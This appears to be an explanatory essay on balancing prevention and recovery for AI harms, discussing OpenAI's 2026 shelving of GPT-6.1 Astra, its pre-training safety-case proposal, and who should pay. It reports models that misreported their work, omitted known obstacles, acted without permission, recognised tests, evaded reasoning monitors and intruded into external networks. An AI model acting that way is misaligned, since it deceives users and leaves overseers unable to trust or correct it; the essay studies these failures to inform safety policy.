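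Some decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, cannot be undone, even before they cause harm. When OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Resilience measures elsewhere might limit what people do with the copies, but the developer cannot count on correcting its mistake.

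### Four harms compared

How much to rely on each approach depends on whether people can foresee a harm and, separately, whether they can undo it.

| | People can largely undo the harm | People cannot undo the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Fairly easy to foresee** | Biased hiring decisions: test beforehand, keep records, reopen wrong rejections | A failed AI service in a hospital: fix known faults and have a fallback that starts before patients are hurt |
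| **Hard to foresee in detail** | An agent's intrusion into another company's network: detect, contain and restore | Help with a novel biological weapon: restrict access until safeguards are good enough |

Before using a hiring system, an employer can test it for bias by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or sex. If bias appears later, the employer can reconsider the people it rejected, provided it has kept their applications. But the longer the bias goes unnoticed, the harder it is to correct the harm, because the job may already be filled and the applicant may have lost months of pay.

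The hospital's software failure causes irreversible harm only if it lasts long enough. Restarting the software cannot bring back a patient who died while it was down. Suppose patients start to suffer lasting harm after 30 minutes without the service. A manual process that starts within 20 minutes prevents nearly all of this harm, while one that takes 50 minutes to start leaves patients exposed to it for 20 minutes. So even when a harm is irreversible, recovery can help alongside prevention if it comes before the injury.

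After July, few people could call intrusions by AI agents unforeseeable in general, but the route and target of any particular intrusion remain hard to predict. The victim can close the route afterwards and replace its passwords, but some intrusions still belong in the right-hand column. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) mentions an experimental OpenAI model that accessed an Australian health system database. If an intruder publishes patients' records, the health system can't make them private again.

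Analysts can foresee that somebody might seek help with a biological weapon, but not which new organism might result. An epidemic could kill people long before anyone developed a vaccine. Disease monitoring and stocks of protective equipment would reduce the deaths, and controls on laboratory materials might stop the attacker earlier. These measures are worth having, but they are not good enough to justify releasing an AI model carelessly. OpenAI treats its GPT-6.2 models as having reached the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, yet has released them with safeguards. Its decision depends on those safeguards working, and some risk remains.

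### Two OpenAI decisions in September 2026

OpenAI's decision to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, announced on 28 September, was preventive. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users the truth about what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that was unsafe. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

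According to Mint, the model had also improved by becoming less "lazy", meaning it was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. A customer might like an agent that keeps trying until it has booked a flight, but not if it uses a colleague's credit card to do so.

OpenAI learned this without harm to customers because it found the fault before release. But the product was delayed, and users missed whatever they would have gained from it. The delay was fairly short. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement.

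*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger thezvi of OpenAI's safety report on the new models, quotes the company's finding that they performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in real use. The more often this happens, the less a developer can learn before release and the more it depends on catching faults afterwards.

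Shelving a model also does not address the danger inside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system in-house doesn't eliminate its risks, according to Exame. OpenAI's second decision, on 29 September, addressed this danger by proposing that developers prepare a safety case before a large reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI would require the argument earlier, before training.

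The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts of the proposal: alignment training, containment and monitoring. To improve alignment, developers would stop rewarding models for cheating on tasks. To improve containment, they would use partly trained versions of the model to attack its sandbox and close the gaps they found. They would also monitor the training run for misaligned actions and keep records that neither an agent nor a careless employee could alter.

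The proposal also includes steps to take after something goes wrong. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* explains that a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Developers would also need to be able to trace where they had used a misaligned model's output, for example as training data for another model, so that they could remove its effects. A safety case written this way covers both sides of the bow tie, and whoever writes it has to explain why the barriers together are sufficient.

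Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would each have a veto over a run. This protects against one overconfident manager, but all of them work for the company that pays for the delay. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jasper Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for shelving the model but argues that a private company should not be the one making that decision. OpenAI's proposal doesn't answer this objection. It is also more a goal than a finished method, since the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need separate arguments for using the model internally and for releasing it.

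The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wants a model's blocked attempts to count as incidents too. OpenAI's alert scale already includes some attempts. Counting all of them would help risk analysts, because in the example with 20 attempts and two escapes, a company that recorded only the escapes would discard nine-tenths of its evidence.

### Who should pay?

Developers should pay for most of the prevention inside their models and laboratories, because they control both and profit from the result. Competition makes this difficult. OpenAI says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models put it at a disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind. OpenAI has an interest in rules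 that also slow its rivals, but the problem is real. If monitoring adds a fifth to one company's computing bill and nothing to another's, the second can charge less.

Those harmed by an AI failure bear the recovery costs first, even though they may never have bought the developer's product. After its agents entered Australian government systems, OpenAI apologised for how it had handled and reported the incident, and promised to pay for cybersecurity measures and give the affected bodies dedicated support, according to Mesazhi's *OpenAI anulon GPT-6.1 Astra për shkak të shqetësimeve të sigurisë*. But OpenAI is a rich company that made this promise voluntarily and under pressure, and a start-up might not be able to afford the same help.

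thezvi would accept some expected damage from a laboratory's experiments if it were well within the company's ability to pay and the company did pay. He sees unbounded damage as a very different matter. This is a useful dividing line, and regulators could enforce it in advance. Marchant and Stevens list financial assurance mandates among their resilience tools. Under such a mandate, a company has to show beforehand, for instance with insurance or a bond, that it could cover the losses it might cause.

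Making developers repay every loss in full would also weaken their customers' incentive to prepare for failures. Suppose an AI service fails once a year, costing a hospital $1 million, and a fallback costing $100,000 a year would halve the loss. If the developer repays whatever the hospital loses, the hospital gains nothing by buying the fallback. If the contract instead sets a flat payment of $600,000 for each outage, buying the fallback saves the hospital $500,000 and leaves it $400,000 better off. The developer still has good reason to prevent outages. The hospital should bear part of the fallback's cost anyway, since the fallback would also help in a power cut.

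Some defences, such as disease monitoring or security support for small schools and clinics, protect people whom no contract covers. Governments would have to fund most of these, perhaps through a levy on large AI developers.

### How could a regulator tell whether the balance is right?

In the example of the escaping agents, 10% of attempts get past the left side of the bow tie and 20% of escapes get past the right. Halving either figure would reduce harmful escapes from 0.4 to 0.2 a year, so a regulator could ask a company what each halving would cost. If a better sandbox would cost $30 million and a faster response $3 million, the company has probably neglected its response. This comparison works only for harms that a response can limit. For the biological weapon, a regulator would have to set a minimum standard of prevention first and use the comparison only for the remaining risk.

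The regulator would need figures it can check. OpenAI has suggested basing capability limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The scores OpenAI has published also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

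A year without reported incidents could mean that the barriers are good or that nobody is detecting the escapes. An inspector could find out by staging a harmless, unannounced imitation of an escape and timing the alert and the shutdown separately. In a hospital, she could ask when staff last worked without the AI service and how many of those on duty could do so now. If use of the service has doubled since the last drill, the old result no longer shows that the fallback is adequate.

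The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which Linkov lists among the EU's main resilience laws, gives banks and other financial firms a common framework for managing digital risks. With AI, one authority may inspect a model's developer and another the hospital that uses it. The first would see how often the model fails, and the second how long patients can wait when it does. They would have to share those figures to judge whether to spend the next dollar on a safer model or a better fallback.
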